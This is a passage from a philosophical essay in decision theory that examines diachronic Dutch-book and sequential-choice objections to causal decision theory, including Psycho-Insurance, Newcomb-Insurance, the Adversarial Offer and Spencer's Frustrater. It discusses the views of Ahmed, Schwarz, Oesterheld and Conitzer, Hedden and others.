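Even with the test in place, a causal theorist needs to explain why the ranking should matter. In Newcomb's problem, a friend who has looked inside the box will advise the agent to take both boxes whatever he has seen. When she is deciding whether to press the button, with the bet still to come, the friend's advice depends on the prediction. If the predictor expected her to press, the friend will advise her to press and lose 50 cents, because not pressing would cost her $1.50. With p at 0.7, she thinks this is probably what he would say, yet according to best-equilibrium CDT she should not press. Once she has settled on not pressing, she expects the friend to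 agree, but only because her decision has made her more confident that the predictor made the more favourable prediction, which was already fixed and which she did nothing to bring about.

The best defence is probably that causal reasoning alone cannot decide between the equilibria, since each act is best by causal standards once she has settled on it. Joyce's evidential autonomy thesis would let her set aside whatever made her 72% confident of pressing. She then needs some way to choose, and comparing expected payoffs is a natural one. This differs from the reasoning that causal theorists reject in Newcomb's problem, where she would want to abandon the act that brings the better news as soon as she had settled on it.

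That makes the position coherent, but it is still a concession to EDT. A causal theorist who ranks equilibria accepts that, among acts she could stand by, she should prefer one because of what it indicates about a fact she cannot affect. A permissive theorist can avoid this concession but must then allow the agent to settle on pressing, and that state is odd too. Joyce says that it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it", and the agent comes close to this. She reasons that she is likely to press, so the predictor probably expected it, so she should press to win her bet. Her argument escapes Joyce's charge, if it does, because the middle step is about the prediction, which affects what she will win.

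### Whether she would still have taken the bet

Another reply from Schwarz might save even permissive CDT. An agent who is settled on pressing compares a certain loss of 50 cents with the $1.50 she thinks she would lose by not pressing. The second figure depends on the assumption that, if she hadn't pressed, she would still have bet that the predictor was right. Schwarz questions this. If she would instead have declined the bet, not pressing would have cost her nothing, which is better than losing 50 cents. Pressing would then not be an equilibrium, and even a permissive theorist could not recommend it.

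Whether she would have taken the bet depends on what she would have believed. Schwarz compares her to a two-boxer who has $1,000 and is sure that the opaque box is empty. If the two-boxer had taken only the opaque box, he might have expected to find a million in it, or he might still have been sure that it was empty. Schwarz thinks the second answer is defensible. To make the first look odd, he supposes that the two-boxer enjoys finding out that he was wrong and values the experience at $2,000. If one-boxing would have made him confident of a million, he should have taken only the opaque box, because the surprise of finding it empty would have been worth more to him than the extra $1,000. If he would have gone on believing that the box was empty, he would have had no surprise to look forward to.

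By the same reasoning, an agent who is sure that the predictor expected her to press would still have believed this if she hadn't pressed. She would have thought that he was wrong, and she would have declined the bet. The same general problem arises in game theory. People who reason backwards assume that a player will be rational at every later stage, but if she could reach a stage only by choosing irrationally, it is less clear what to assume about her beliefs there.

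But this reply faces a serious difficulty. If she surprised herself by not pressing, she would see what she had done before she had to bet. She would take it as strong evidence that the predictor had foreseen it, and she would take the bet. Schwarz needs the agent in the imagined situation to keep a belief that the real agent would give up. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that an agent's credences in conditionals of the form "if I did this, that would result" collapse into ordinary evidential probabilities once she conditions on having done the act. This suggests that the agent would lose the belief Schwarz relies on if she performed the act, though it doesn't refute him, since he is concerned with an act she is confident she will *not* perform.

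The reply may also prove too much. Schwarz applies it only to the agent who is settled on pressing, but it seems to apply just as well to the other decisions. Suppose that in each case, if the agent acted differently, she would keep her present belief about the prediction and choose her bet based on it.

| She is settled on | Expected payoff | What she would have done instead | Payoff if she had |
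|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing | −$0.50 | Not press, decline the bet | $0 |
| Not pressing | $0.50 | Press, decline the bet | $1.00 |
| Taking one box | $125 | Take both, bet "inaccurate" | $175 |
| Taking both boxes | $25 | Take one, bet "inaccurate" | $75 |

In every row, she would have done better by acting differently. Not pressing, which is how best-equilibrium CDT avoided the Dutch book, is therefore no more stable than pressing. The only equilibrium is even indecision, so a best-equilibrium theorist has to accept it.

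If the predictor can only guess how her indecision will end, this does her no harm, because she declines the bet. If he can foresee her act, she may press, become confident that he expected it, take the bet and lose 50 cents for certain. This will happen on about half the occasions she faces the problem. A causal theorist who relies on the best equilibrium to escape the Dutch book therefore has good reason to reject Schwarz's further reply and hold that an agent who had pressed against her own expectations would still have taken the bet.

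## Must rational choices add up to a rational plan?

Best-equilibrium CDT avoids the certain loss in Psycho-Insurance but still has the agent carry out a dominated plan in Newcomb-Insurance. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this plan can no longer use the usual argument for two-boxing in the original problem.

### From single choices to sequences

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* presents his argument as starting from the could-have-done-better principle, which is about single choices. On this principle, an agent should not choose an act if she knows it would make her worse off than some identifiable alternative.

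The word "identifiable" limits the principle to cases where the agent knows of a particular option that would pay more than the one she chooses. Suppose a contestant can open one of two doors or walk away with $20. One door hides $100 and the other a bill for $100, and she has no idea which is which. If she walks away, she doesn't break the principle, because she knows that one of the doors would have paid more but not which one. A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem does break it, because she knows that taking both boxes would make her $1,000 richer.

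The argument then has four steps:

1. Two-boxers rely on the could-have-done-better principle.
2. Whatever supports that principle also supports a sequential version: an agent should not make a sequence of choices if she knows in advance that it would make her worse off than some identifiable alternative sequence.
3. An agent who follows CDT breaks the sequential version in Newcomb-Insurance.
4. She must therefore reject the sequential version, and with it whatever supported the original principle.

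Ahmed concludes that the original principle is "completely unmotivated". He rejects both principles, so he does not need the sequential version to be true. His target is someone who accepts the principle for single choices but not for sequences, so the argument depends on step 2.

### The later self as another player

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* rejects that step. The reason for the single-choice principle is that an agent should make the most of her situation. At stage 1 she can choose her boxes but not her bet, which she will decide on later. At stage 2 she can choose her bet but can no longer change her boxes. She never has the better sequence as an option, so she should treat her later choice as she would treat another person's.

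A could-have-done-better principle is clearly wrong for groups of people. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two prisoners separately. Each will get a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent. When both inform, each knows that a different pair of choices would have been better for both, but neither could make both choices.

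Newcomb-Insurance has a similar structure. Suppose the predictor expected one-boxing.

| | Bet "accurate" | Bet "inaccurate" |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $125 | $75 |
| Take both boxes | $25 | $175 |

An agent who takes one box and bets "accurate" could have had $175 only by changing both choices. Changing only her choice of boxes would have cost her $100, and changing only her bet would have cost her $50. An agent who presses the button and bets in Psycho-Insurance is in a similar position if the predictor expected her to press. She loses 50 cents, and would have lost nothing if she had changed both choices. Changing only the first would have raised her loss to $1.50, and changing only the second would have raised it to $1.

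For this reason she need not regret anything. At stage 2 she may think that she should have taken both boxes, because she could then bet "inaccurate" and finish with $175. But if she had taken both boxes, she would have gone on to bet "accurate" and finished with $25.

The advice of the friend who has looked inside the box illustrates the same point. If she asks him for a whole plan, he will always recommend one that includes betting "inaccurate". But if she asks only about the boxes, and he knows she will bet "accurate" afterwards, he will tell her to do whatever the predictor expected.

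The comparison with the prisoners is not perfect, because their interests conflict, whereas she wants the largest total payoff at both stages. She is more like two friends who each go to the worse of two cafés because each expects to find the other there. The friends could solve their problem by talking the evening before, but she could not solve hers by leaving herself a note. If she takes both boxes and leaves a note telling herself to bet "inaccurate", she will no longer want that bet by the time she reads it, so by her own standards she should ignore the note.

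### Nothing new between the stages

The control reply shows that the sequential principle is not true in general. One might still expect it to hold for an agent whose desires stay the same, who updates her beliefs properly, and who knows that she will choose rationally later. The agent in Newcomb-Insurance seems to meet all these conditions.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* considers a case in which, at stage 1, she has already decided to take both boxes and is sure that she will. By stage 2, only her beliefs about where she is in the sequence have changed, and these seem irrelevant to the bet. If so, she might as well make both choices at the same moment, and two choices made at the same moment seem to amount to one choice of a pair. Yet according to CDT, she should bet "accurate" if she chooses the boxes and then the bet, even though every pair that includes "accurate" is dominated if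 she chooses a pair.

According to causal decision theory, the two cases differ in what the agent controls. She can bring about the better pair of choices if she makes both at once, but not if she makes them a minute apart.

Other theories also recommend different choices before and after some event, and Oesterheld and Conitzer do not object to that in itself. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends committing to one-boxing, and even paying to do so, before the predictor has observed the agent, but it recommends taking both boxes afterwards. A causal theorist can reply that the agent lost her influence over the contents of the opaque box in between. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that a difference in advice is much harder to defend when no such event separates the choices, as in a two-stage case of their own.

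Ahmed's cases do contain an event of this kind. The bet is about whether the prediction turns out right, which the agent can influence until she takes her boxes but not afterwards. A critic may answer that she lost this influence only by using it as she had already decided to, so nothing happened that she did not expect. This is true, but she has still lost some influence, and CDT is a theory about influence.

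I think the control reply therefore succeeds against step 2. A two-boxer can consistently say that an agent should not choose what she knows to be the worse of her options, and deny that this extends to sequences of choices that were never among her options. But the two-boxer must also accept that a minute's delay between the choices can reverse which bet the agent should make, even if nothing happens in that minute.

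### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

Schwarz separates several things that a philosopher might mean by asking choices to fit together. He calls a plan *choosable* if it would be a rational choice for an agent whose options were whole plans. A plan is *implementable* if, at each stage, she could rationally choose the act that it specifies. He assumes that her basic desires stay the same and that no relevant information about the world arrives between the stages. Three principles then link the two ideas:

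- **Carrying out:** if a plan is choosable, it is implementable.
- **Continuation:** if a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it is still choosable once the agent has carried out the first part.
- **Converse:** if a plan is implementable, it is choosable.

For a causal theorist, the converse principle is almost the same as the sequential could-have-done-better principle. Permissive CDT does better than best-equilibrium CDT on the other two principles.

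| Principle | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out | Holds, with possible exceptions | Fails in Newcomb-Insurance With A Coin |
| Continuation | Holds | Fails in Two Buttons |
| Converse | Fails in Newcomb-Insurance | Fails in Newcomb-Insurance |

The original Newcomb-Insurance problem is not a counterexample to the carrying-out principle, but only because none of its four plans is choosable. Whichever plan the agent expects to follow, another has a higher causal value.

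Permissive CDT satisfies the continuation principle. To see why, suppose no plan has a higher causal expected utility than P, according to an agent's credences conditional on her following P. Then no plan that begins like P but ends differently has a higher one. Once she has carried out the beginning of P, her credences conditional on finishing it are the same as her earlier credences conditional on following P. So no other ending is better than P's.

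The carrying-out principle needs more assumptions, because at each stage she compares single acts and has to predict what she would do after each. Schwarz shows that permissive CDT satisfies the principle if she knows what she would go on to do and if a technical assumption about how supposing an act works holds. He leaves open what happens when she doesn't know.

An example shows how the principle might then fail. An agent can take $60 now, or wait and then pick one of two envelopes. One envelope holds $100, and she thinks it is equally likely to be either. Waiting and taking the left one is worth $50 to her, and so is waiting and taking the right one, so the best plan is to take the $60. But suppose she also thinks that someone has foreseen which envelope she would pick and has put the money there. Waiting, without any particular envelope in mind, is then worth $100 to her, so she would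 wait even though the best plan is to take the $60.

### Newcomb-Insurance With A Coin

In this variant, the agent can let a fair coin choose her boxes. The predictor can be wrong only about how the coin lands. The payoffs in the last two rows are averages over heads and tails.

| Plan | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
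| Take both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "accurate" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "inaccurate" | $125 | $25 |

If she had to choose a whole plan, only the last would be stable. The first four are as unstable as they were without the coin. An agent who has settled on tossing the coin thinks the columns are equally likely, so betting "inaccurate" is worth $75 to her on average, and no other plan is worth more.

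If she instead decides one stage at a time, best-equilibrium CDT requires her to take one box and bet "accurate", and she collects $125. The only choosable plan is therefore one she should not carry out. Permissive CDT avoids this conflict because tossing is also stable at stage 1, and the theory permits it even though it is less lucrative.

With a 95% reliable predictor, she would toss whether she chose a whole plan or one act at a time, but different stakes bring the conflict back. Suppose a losing bet on "accurate" costs $50 instead of $75, and a winning bet on "inaccurate" pays $50. An agent settled on taking one box and betting "accurate" then values this at

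0.95 × 125 − 0.05 × 50 = $116.25,

and tossing at $107.50, so she can stand by taking one box. If she had to choose a whole plan, she would still have to toss, and could expect only $62.50.

### Why more control can be bad news

Strangely, an agent does worse when she can make both choices at once. Schwarz attributes this to the predictor treating the two kinds of agent differently. An agent who chooses in stages can settle on taking one box, and the predictor foresees this and puts $100 in it. An agent who controls both choices can't settle on one box, because she would see that she could do better. She has to toss a coin, so the predictor can only guess, and the chance that the box holds $100 falls to one half.

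Control over both stages never hurts the agent if the contents of the box are held fixed. If the box is full, both agents can expect $125. If it is empty, the agent who tosses and bets "inaccurate" can expect $25, while the agent who takes one box and bets "accurate" loses $75. But having control over both stages is also evidence that the box is less likely to be full, and in this case that lowers her expected payoff by more than the control raises it. Schwarz argues that, leaving aside exceptions like the envelopes, best-equilibrium CDT fails the carrying-out principle only where joint control is bad news in this way.

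He adds that an agent who had the power to bind her later choice should not use it. A causal theorist seems to have trouble following this advice. Suppose the agent has the power but has decided to leave it unused, take one box and bet "accurate". She expects $125, but she can see that binding herself to take both boxes and bet "inaccurate" would get her $175, since the $100 is already there. Leaving the power unused is therefore not ratifiable. She has good reason to hope that she lacks the power, but once she has it, she has a reason under CDT to use it.

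Two Buttons shows the same thing for the continuation principle. An agent can press one button at stage 1 and another at stage 2. A predictor has predicted both choices and wired the buttons accordingly, and she is certain that the predictions are right.

| Plan | Prediction: first button only | Any other prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press the first only | $12 | $0 |
| Press the second only | $12 | $0 |
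| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

At the start, pressing both buttons is the only choosable plan. An agent who settled on pressing just the first would expect $12 but see that pressing neither would pay $15. If she settled on pressing just the second, or on pressing neither, she would expect $0 but see that pressing both would pay $10.

Now suppose she has pressed the first button. Stopping there is now stable because she can no longer press neither. Pressing the second button is also stable, but it is worth $10, while stopping is worth $12. Best-equilibrium CDT therefore recommends stopping, even though the plan she chose was to press both.

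Schwarz does not think much depends on the continuation principle. If carrying out a plan would be irrational anyway, he sees no reason why the agent's attitude to the plan should stay the same while she carries it out. In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow raises a further difficulty with a case in which the agent cannot settle on any plan and can pay to exchange her first pick after making it. She ends up paying, although every plan that includes paying is dominated. Schwarz replies that the case may not meet the principle's conditions, because the agent learns something from her pick that she could not have foreseen, but he admits that the case is worrying.

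### Resolute choice

A different response is to change the agent so that she follows her plan. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) describes Edward McClennen's idea of *resolute choice*. A resolute agent makes a plan for the whole sequence and keeps to it, although she could depart from it and might be expected to want to. On Rabinowicz's reading, McClennen thinks her later self has reason to comply because the plan is a fair compromise that benefits both her earlier and later selves, not because the earlier self can simply give the later one orders.

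This would protect a follower of CDT from the certain loss in Psycho-Insurance. No resolute agent would plan to press and bet, since doing neither is better in both states. But resoluteness can also commit her to a larger expected loss. Suppose p, her credence that the predictor expected her to press, is 0.3 and stays there while she plans. Her best plan by causal standards is to press and decline the bet, which is worth 40 cents to her. Once she has pressed, she becomes 95% confident that the predictor expected it. Taking the bet would now guarantee a loss of 50 cents, but she keeps to her plan and declines it, which leaves her with an expected loss of 90 cents.

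With p at 0.7, her best plan is to neither press the button nor take the bet. After she leaves the button alone, she is 95% confident that the predictor was right, and the plan requires her to turn down the bet, which is worth 40 cents to her. She ends up with $0, which is better than the certain loss a sophisticated agent would take at the same p. But it is hard to see whom the compromise benefits at stage 2, when she would do better on average by taking the bet.

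Resolution also does badly in Newcomb-Insurance. Suppose her credence q that the predictor expected one-boxing is 0.7. Her best plan is then to take both boxes and bet "inaccurate", which she values at $115. Following this plan avoids a dominated one, but once she has taken both boxes, she expects to lose $15 if she keeps to it and would be certain of gaining $25 if she dropped it.

A causal theorist may object that p and q would not stay fixed while the agent planned. But if they change with her intentions, none of the four plans is stable in either case, so she cannot settle on one. Resolute choice does not help her here, because it only makes an agent carry out a plan she has already chosen.

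### Choosing by whole policies

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider building the commitment into the theory. A follower of what they call *policy-CDT* works out which policy for the whole sequence she would have committed to beforehand under CDT. She then acts on that policy at every stage, even though she never committed to it.

Their main objection is about what "beforehand" means. Suppose that on Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor observes her, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. If she could have committed on Thursday, she would have committed to one-boxing, because the commitment would have influenced what the predictor saw on Friday. So if "beforehand" means before her first decision, she should take one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint, her first decision would come on Saturday, after the prediction, so she should take both boxes.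 What she should do on Saturday would therefore depend on whether she had an unrelated decision to make on Thursday.

In McClennen's terms, policy-CDT violates *separability*, the requirement that what an agent should do now must not depend on her past decisions. Oesterheld and Conitzer also ask what policy-CDT should recommend when a married couple with one bank account, the same beliefs and the same decision theory split the stages between them. The same question arises with the button. If a husband presses it and his wife accepts the bet, the couple loses 50 cents for certain, and a defender of policy-CDT would have to explain whether they count as one agent.

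In Ahmed's cases, policy-CDT's recommendations depend on whether the imagined commitment comes before or after the prediction. If it comes after, policy-CDT is just resolute choice, with the same drawbacks. If it comes before, and would have influenced the prediction with 95% reliability, then not pressing and betting is worth 40 cents, and taking one box and betting "accurate" is worth $115. EDT assigns the same values, and the policy for Newcomb-Insurance is still dominated. The agent would also take one box in the original Newcomb problem, so a causal theorist who answers Ahmed this way has to agree with him about taking one box.

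### General doubts about losses over time

Some philosophers distrust any argument that infers irrationality from a loss spread over several choices. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that the "ought" of rationality applies only to decisions that an agent can make at the time. What she can achieve later depends on whether she will carry out her present decision, and she may be unable to ensure that she will, or may be wrong about whether she will. On this view, a sequence of acts is not an option, so it makes no sense to say that she ought not to have performed it.

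One of Hedden's examples is Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young socialist who will inherit $100,000 at 60 and knows that he will be a conservative by then. He can now sign away $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give the other $50,000 to right-wing ones. He would rather give nothing than make both gifts, since they would cancel out, and he will still think so at 60. But he has no control over his older self. So he signs now, gives the rest away at 60, and wastes the whole inheritance without making an irrational decision. Hedden compares such cases to a Prisoner's Dilemma between stages of one life.

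Hedden's examples involve no predictor, and the nobleman's politics change, whereas the agent at the button always wants the same thing. But his argument is about what counts as an option, and it does not depend on why the later choice is outside the agent's present control. If it is sound, it supports the control reply in both of Ahmed's cases. Hedden also makes an exception that fits with Schwarz's remarks about joint control. An agent can decide *on* a sequence at one time, and if she is convinced that she would carry out whatever she decided, it may be irrational for her to settle only the first step.

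However, his view does not exonerate CDT. He thinks a loss over time may or may not come from a fault, and that philosophers have to find the fault independently. Mira's fault is easy to find because she changed her credence about the weather without new evidence. The suspected fault of the agent who presses with p at 0.3 is that she ignored what pressing would indicate about the prediction. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether that is a fault, and their disagreement does not depend on the bets she is offered.

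Isaac Levi gave another defence of agents in these situations, which Rabinowicz sets out and criticises. Levi pointed out that an agent who loses money over several stages need never choose an act that is worse than another act available to her at the time. On this view, the losses are like a tax on her attitudes, and having to pay a tax is not irrational. Rabinowicz replies with the case of an agent who could settle the whole sequence at the start but decides on each offer as it comes. The better sequence is available to this agent, just as rejecting all the bets is available to someone who considers each one separately on a single occasion.

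That reply works less well for a follower of CDT. In Rabinowicz's examples, letting the agent settle everything at the start changes nothing else about her situation. In Newcomb-Insurance With A Coin, it removes the decision that would have brought her $125 and leaves her with one worth $75. In Psycho-Insurance, without a coin, it leaves her with no plan she can stand by.

Rabinowicz shows that, in the standard examples, an agent who understands the offers can suffer a sure loss only if she makes her decisions separately. He concludes that people who are going to decide things one at a time had better not have attitudes that expose them to such a loss. This conditional advice is more modest than the claim that exploitable agents are irrational, but he thinks it has real force because nobody can settle every future choice in advance. Applied to Psycho-Insurance, it gives an agent a practical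 reason to avoid any version of CDT that lets her press and then bet, though it does not show that such a version is false.

A causal theorist could go further and dismiss diachronic Dutch books altogether. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept Dutch books as a reason for maximising expected utility but ignore them when they count against CDT. David Lewis, himself a causal theorist, also used a diachronic Dutch book to defend conditionalisation, the rule that takes the agent's credence to 0.95 once she has pressed the button. Anyone who rejects all such arguments needs another defence of that rule.

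## Paying to avoid or undo one's own choice

A causal theorist can answer Ahmed by saying that an agent controls only her present act, but this reply applies only to cases with at least two choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer begin with a single choice in which a follower of CDT should still expect to lose money. They then add an earlier stage at which the agent pays to avoid making that choice.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

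In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each. A buyer can buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him *not* to buy. Both think the prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer is indifferent to risk, and he has no coin or other device whose result the seller cannot foresee.

| | Prediction: first box | Prediction: second box | Prediction: neither |
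|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first box | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy the second box | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys, it has a 25% chance of containing $3. He pays $1 for something worth 75 cents on average, so his expected loss is 25 cents. Under EDT, he should therefore buy neither.

Under CDT, he uses his present credences about the prediction. Let these be p₁ for the first box, p₂ for the second and p₀ for neither, so that they add up to 1. The first box contains money unless the seller expected him to buy it, so his credence that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For the second box it is p₀ + p₁. Together these come to

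(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 cannot both be below one half. He must therefore think that at least one of the boxes is 50% likely or more to be full, and buying that box is worth at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

to him. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The proof works for any credences, whereas in Psycho-Insurance a CDT agent presses the button only at some values of p. Deliberating for longer doesn't help the buyer either. If he becomes sure that he will buy the first box, buying it is worth −$0.25 to him and buying the second is worth at least $1.25, and the reverse holds if he becomes sure of the second. He can settle only while undecided between the two boxes, when both look better than keeping his dollar. Best-equilibrium CDT avoids the certain loss at the button by choosing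 a better equilibrium, but no better one exists here. If the seller can predict his final pick with 75% accuracy, the buyer still loses 25 cents on average.

### A fee to stay away

The buyer regrets his purchase at once, so the seller might try to make her profit certain by offering to take the box back and refund 90 cents of his dollar. He would accept, because he now values the box at 75 cents. But if he knew about the refund beforehand, he could foresee that he would lose ten cents by buying a box, and he would not buy one.

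Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra offer before the purchase instead. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she won't offer him the boxes if he pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether he will accept, and he cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

On Monday, Tuesday's purchase is a future event that he has to predict, like any other. He knows that he will follow CDT and buy a box, though perhaps not which one, and that it will probably be empty. Refusing Monday's offer is therefore worth

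0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

to him, and accepting it is worth −$0.20. He pays the 20 cents and has lost them for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Any fee below 25 cents would have tempted him.

He would pay on Monday even if he followed EDT that day, as long as he expected to follow CDT on Tuesday. The seller would prefer him to refuse, since she expects to make 25 cents from the boxes and only 20 from the fee.

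The seller knows what is in the boxes, so a critic might object that she knows more than the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to her closed.

### The opt-out and the button

The certain loss of 20 cents resembles the certain loss of 50 cents in Psycho-Insurance, but it comes about in nearly the opposite way.

| | Psycho-Insurance | Adversarial Offer with the opt-out |
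|---|---|---|
| What the predictor predicts | The first choice | The second choice |
| When the agent leaves the correlation out | At stage 1, when valuing the button | At stage 2, when valuing the boxes |
| When the agent uses it | At stage 2, after acting, to judge a bet | At stage 1, before acting, to foresee a loss |
| The choice on which EDT and CDT disagree | Pressing | Buying a box |
| Whether the loss depends on the agent's initial credence | Yes | No |

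In the button case, the harmful choice is pressing the button. Once the agent has pressed it, either theory tells her to take the bet. In the opt-out case, the harmful choice would be buying a box on Tuesday, but the agent pays on Monday to opt out and never reaches that choice. Paying on Monday is sensible for someone who would otherwise buy a box.

The control reply gives CDT an adequate defense of Monday's payment, because on Monday the agent cannot control what he does on Tuesday, but it does not defend Tuesday's purchase. That purchase is a single choice among three options, all open to him at the time, so even a philosopher who distrusts every argument from a series of choices has to decide whether buying the box is rational.

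### Whether the buyer can be unpredictable

The seller needs to predict the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance, although a causal theorist might object that nobody could predict a follower of CDT well enough to set up the case. If she predicts his choice of box with probability ½ + ε, she can put a prize of between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box she expects him to leave. At least one box then always looks worth buying to him, because the prize is above $2, and she still makes a profit on average, because it is below the upper limit. At 51% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.04, so if the prize were $2.02, he would still buy a box and lose about a cent on average.

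Most people are at least that predictable. Rock-paper-scissors has a similar structure, and Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays it by looking for patterns in people's earlier moves. By October 2020 the program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

The causal theorist could insist that a person this predictable is not really following CDT, because CDT requires him to outwit the seller or to act randomly enough that she cannot predict him. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply by considering a buyer that is a deterministic computer program. A seller who knows the program's code can predict its choice perfectly, however clever the code is. The objection would therefore imply that no such program could follow CDT, which they find unsatisfactory. They add that someone who could copy a deterministic agent atom by atom could, in principle,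 predict it too.

They make a similar point against the claim that CDT was never meant for such cases. Adversarial Offer resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantages. Even if Adversarial Offer were outside CDT's scope, predictable agents such as computer programs would still need advice about what to do in it.

### Tossing a coin

Suppose the buyer does have a coin that the seller cannot foresee, and she has put $3 in just one of the boxes. If he lets the coin choose, he finds the money half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But CDT gives him no reason to prefer the coin. He values tossing it at the average of what he thinks the two boxes are worth, which can't exceed the value of the better box. (In Newcomb-Insurance, a sophisticated agent could prefer the coin because tossing it changed which bet she would want afterwards. Here nothing follows the purchase.)

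The buyer might therefore toss the coin when the boxes seem equally good, but CDT does not require him to. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically follows CDT too, and he keeps losing. The seller could also break the tie by putting an extra cent in one box.

A stricter theory might require him to choose a ratifiable act. None of his three original options is ratifiable. If he is sure he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he is sure he will buy neither, both boxes look full. Choosing between the boxes with a fair coin is ratifiable, so under this theory he would toss the coin and make money.

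The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that he will use the coin. She needn't know how it will land, and she may be able to predict the toss as well as any other decision. Then tossing is not ratifiable either, because a buyer who was sure that he would toss would rather keep his dollar. But this version is safer than the original for the ordinary follower of CDT, because he may think the seller probably expected a toss and left the boxes empty, and so buy nothing.

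Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore describe another version, in which the seller can see whether the buyer tosses a coin and empties both boxes if he does. Tossing the coin *causes* the boxes to be empty, so CDT advises against it, and the buyer faces the original problem again. They think noticing a coin toss is no less realistic than predicting a choice. In a further version, the seller does not watch the buyer but raises the prizes to offset the buyer's suspicion that both boxes are empty.

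A defender of ratifiability could still hope that the buyer can hide that he is choosing at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might then just as well declare all Newcomb-like problems impossible or irrelevant. This defence would also make the quality of CDT's advice depend on whether the agent happens to have a source of randomness that nobody else can predict or observe.

### Pessimism about the boxes

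Under policy-CDT, the buyer follows the policy he would have chosen for the whole sequence, so he would refuse Monday's fee. Policy-CDT makes no difference in Adversarial Offer on its own, because the policy there is a single act.

Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about imprecise credences. Perhaps it is unrealistic for the buyer to have one exact credence about each box. He might instead consider several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. He then follows the maximin rule, which compares the lowest expected value each act has under any of these distributions and selects the act for which it is highest.

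If each box has a 25% chance of being full on the distribution least favourable to it, buying either one has a worst-case expected value of −$0.25, so he keeps his dollar. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more on every distribution. The change therefore preserves the causal dominance principle and removes the loss.

It does so by giving up something that an ordinary expected utility maximiser accepts. The two boxes are in effect bets on opposite outcomes, and anyone with a single credence will want at least one. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Seamus Bradley's argument that an agent with imprecise credences should sometimes refuse both of two such bets, though his argument concerns different Dutch books.

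The maximin rule does worse in Psycho-Insurance. Suppose an agent uses it, looks ahead, and considers a range of values for p, some of them above one half. She expects to take the bet either way, so pressing is worth −$0.50 to her whatever p is, while not pressing is worth 0.50 − 2p dollars. If the range goes up to 0.95, the worst case is −$0.50 for pressing and −$1.40 for not pressing, so she presses, takes the bet and loses 50 cents for certain. Under maximin the buyer refuses the boxes, which he can do at no risk, but the only riskless course this agent foresees is to press and then bet, which guarantees a loss.

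### A room with a guaranteed $40

The buyer pays on Monday to have fewer options on Tuesday. Spencer bases his objection in *An argument against causal decision theory* on this kind of preference. In his terms, a decision *guarantees* a sum if the agent knows of a particular option that would pay it, and *forces* a sum if she knows that every option would pay it. His Guaranteed Principle is that a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to one that forces a smaller sum.

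Spencer's argument for the principle starts with a decision in which the agent is forced to take, say, $40. A rational agent should not mind gaining other options while keeping that one, because she can ignore the others if they are worse. She should also prefer being forced to take $40 to being forced to take $35. So she should prefer a decision that includes a sure $40 among its options to one that forces her to take $35. Spencer restricts the principle to perfectly rational agents, since someone with a compulsion to choose badly might have good reason to limit her own options.

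The decision he uses comes from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*, which defends two-boxing but rejects the causal dominance principle that usually supports it. In the Frustrater, an agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B. A reliable predictor put $100 in B if he expected her to take A, $100 in A if he expected her to take B, and $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope.

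The boxes together contain $100 whatever the predictor expected, so their causal values must add up to $100. At least one is therefore worth $50 or more to her, and under CDT she never takes the envelope. If the predictor is almost always right, she nearly always opens an empty box.

Spencer then adds an earlier choice between two rooms. In Room 1 she receives $35, and in Room 2 she faces the Frustrater. Room 2 guarantees $40, because she could take the envelope, so by the Guaranteed Principle she should prefer it. But an agent who knows that she follows CDT foresees that she will take a box and almost certainly find it empty. For her, entering Room 2 is worth close to nothing, and she chooses Room 1. The predictor need not be nearly perfect for this to happen. In one example, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the boxes hold $50 each. If the $100 is in a single box, she thinks she is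 20% likely to choose that box. Room 2 is then worth

0.8 × 0.2 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $26,

still less than $35.

Spencer thinks her mistake is being disposed to take a box, not choosing Room 1. Given how she would behave in Room 2, she does well to stay out. Paying in the opt-out case violates his principle in the same way, since Tuesday's decision guarantees $0 and paying on Monday forces −$0.20. The principle does not apply to Psycho-Insurance, where neither pressing the button nor leaving it alone forces a fixed sum.

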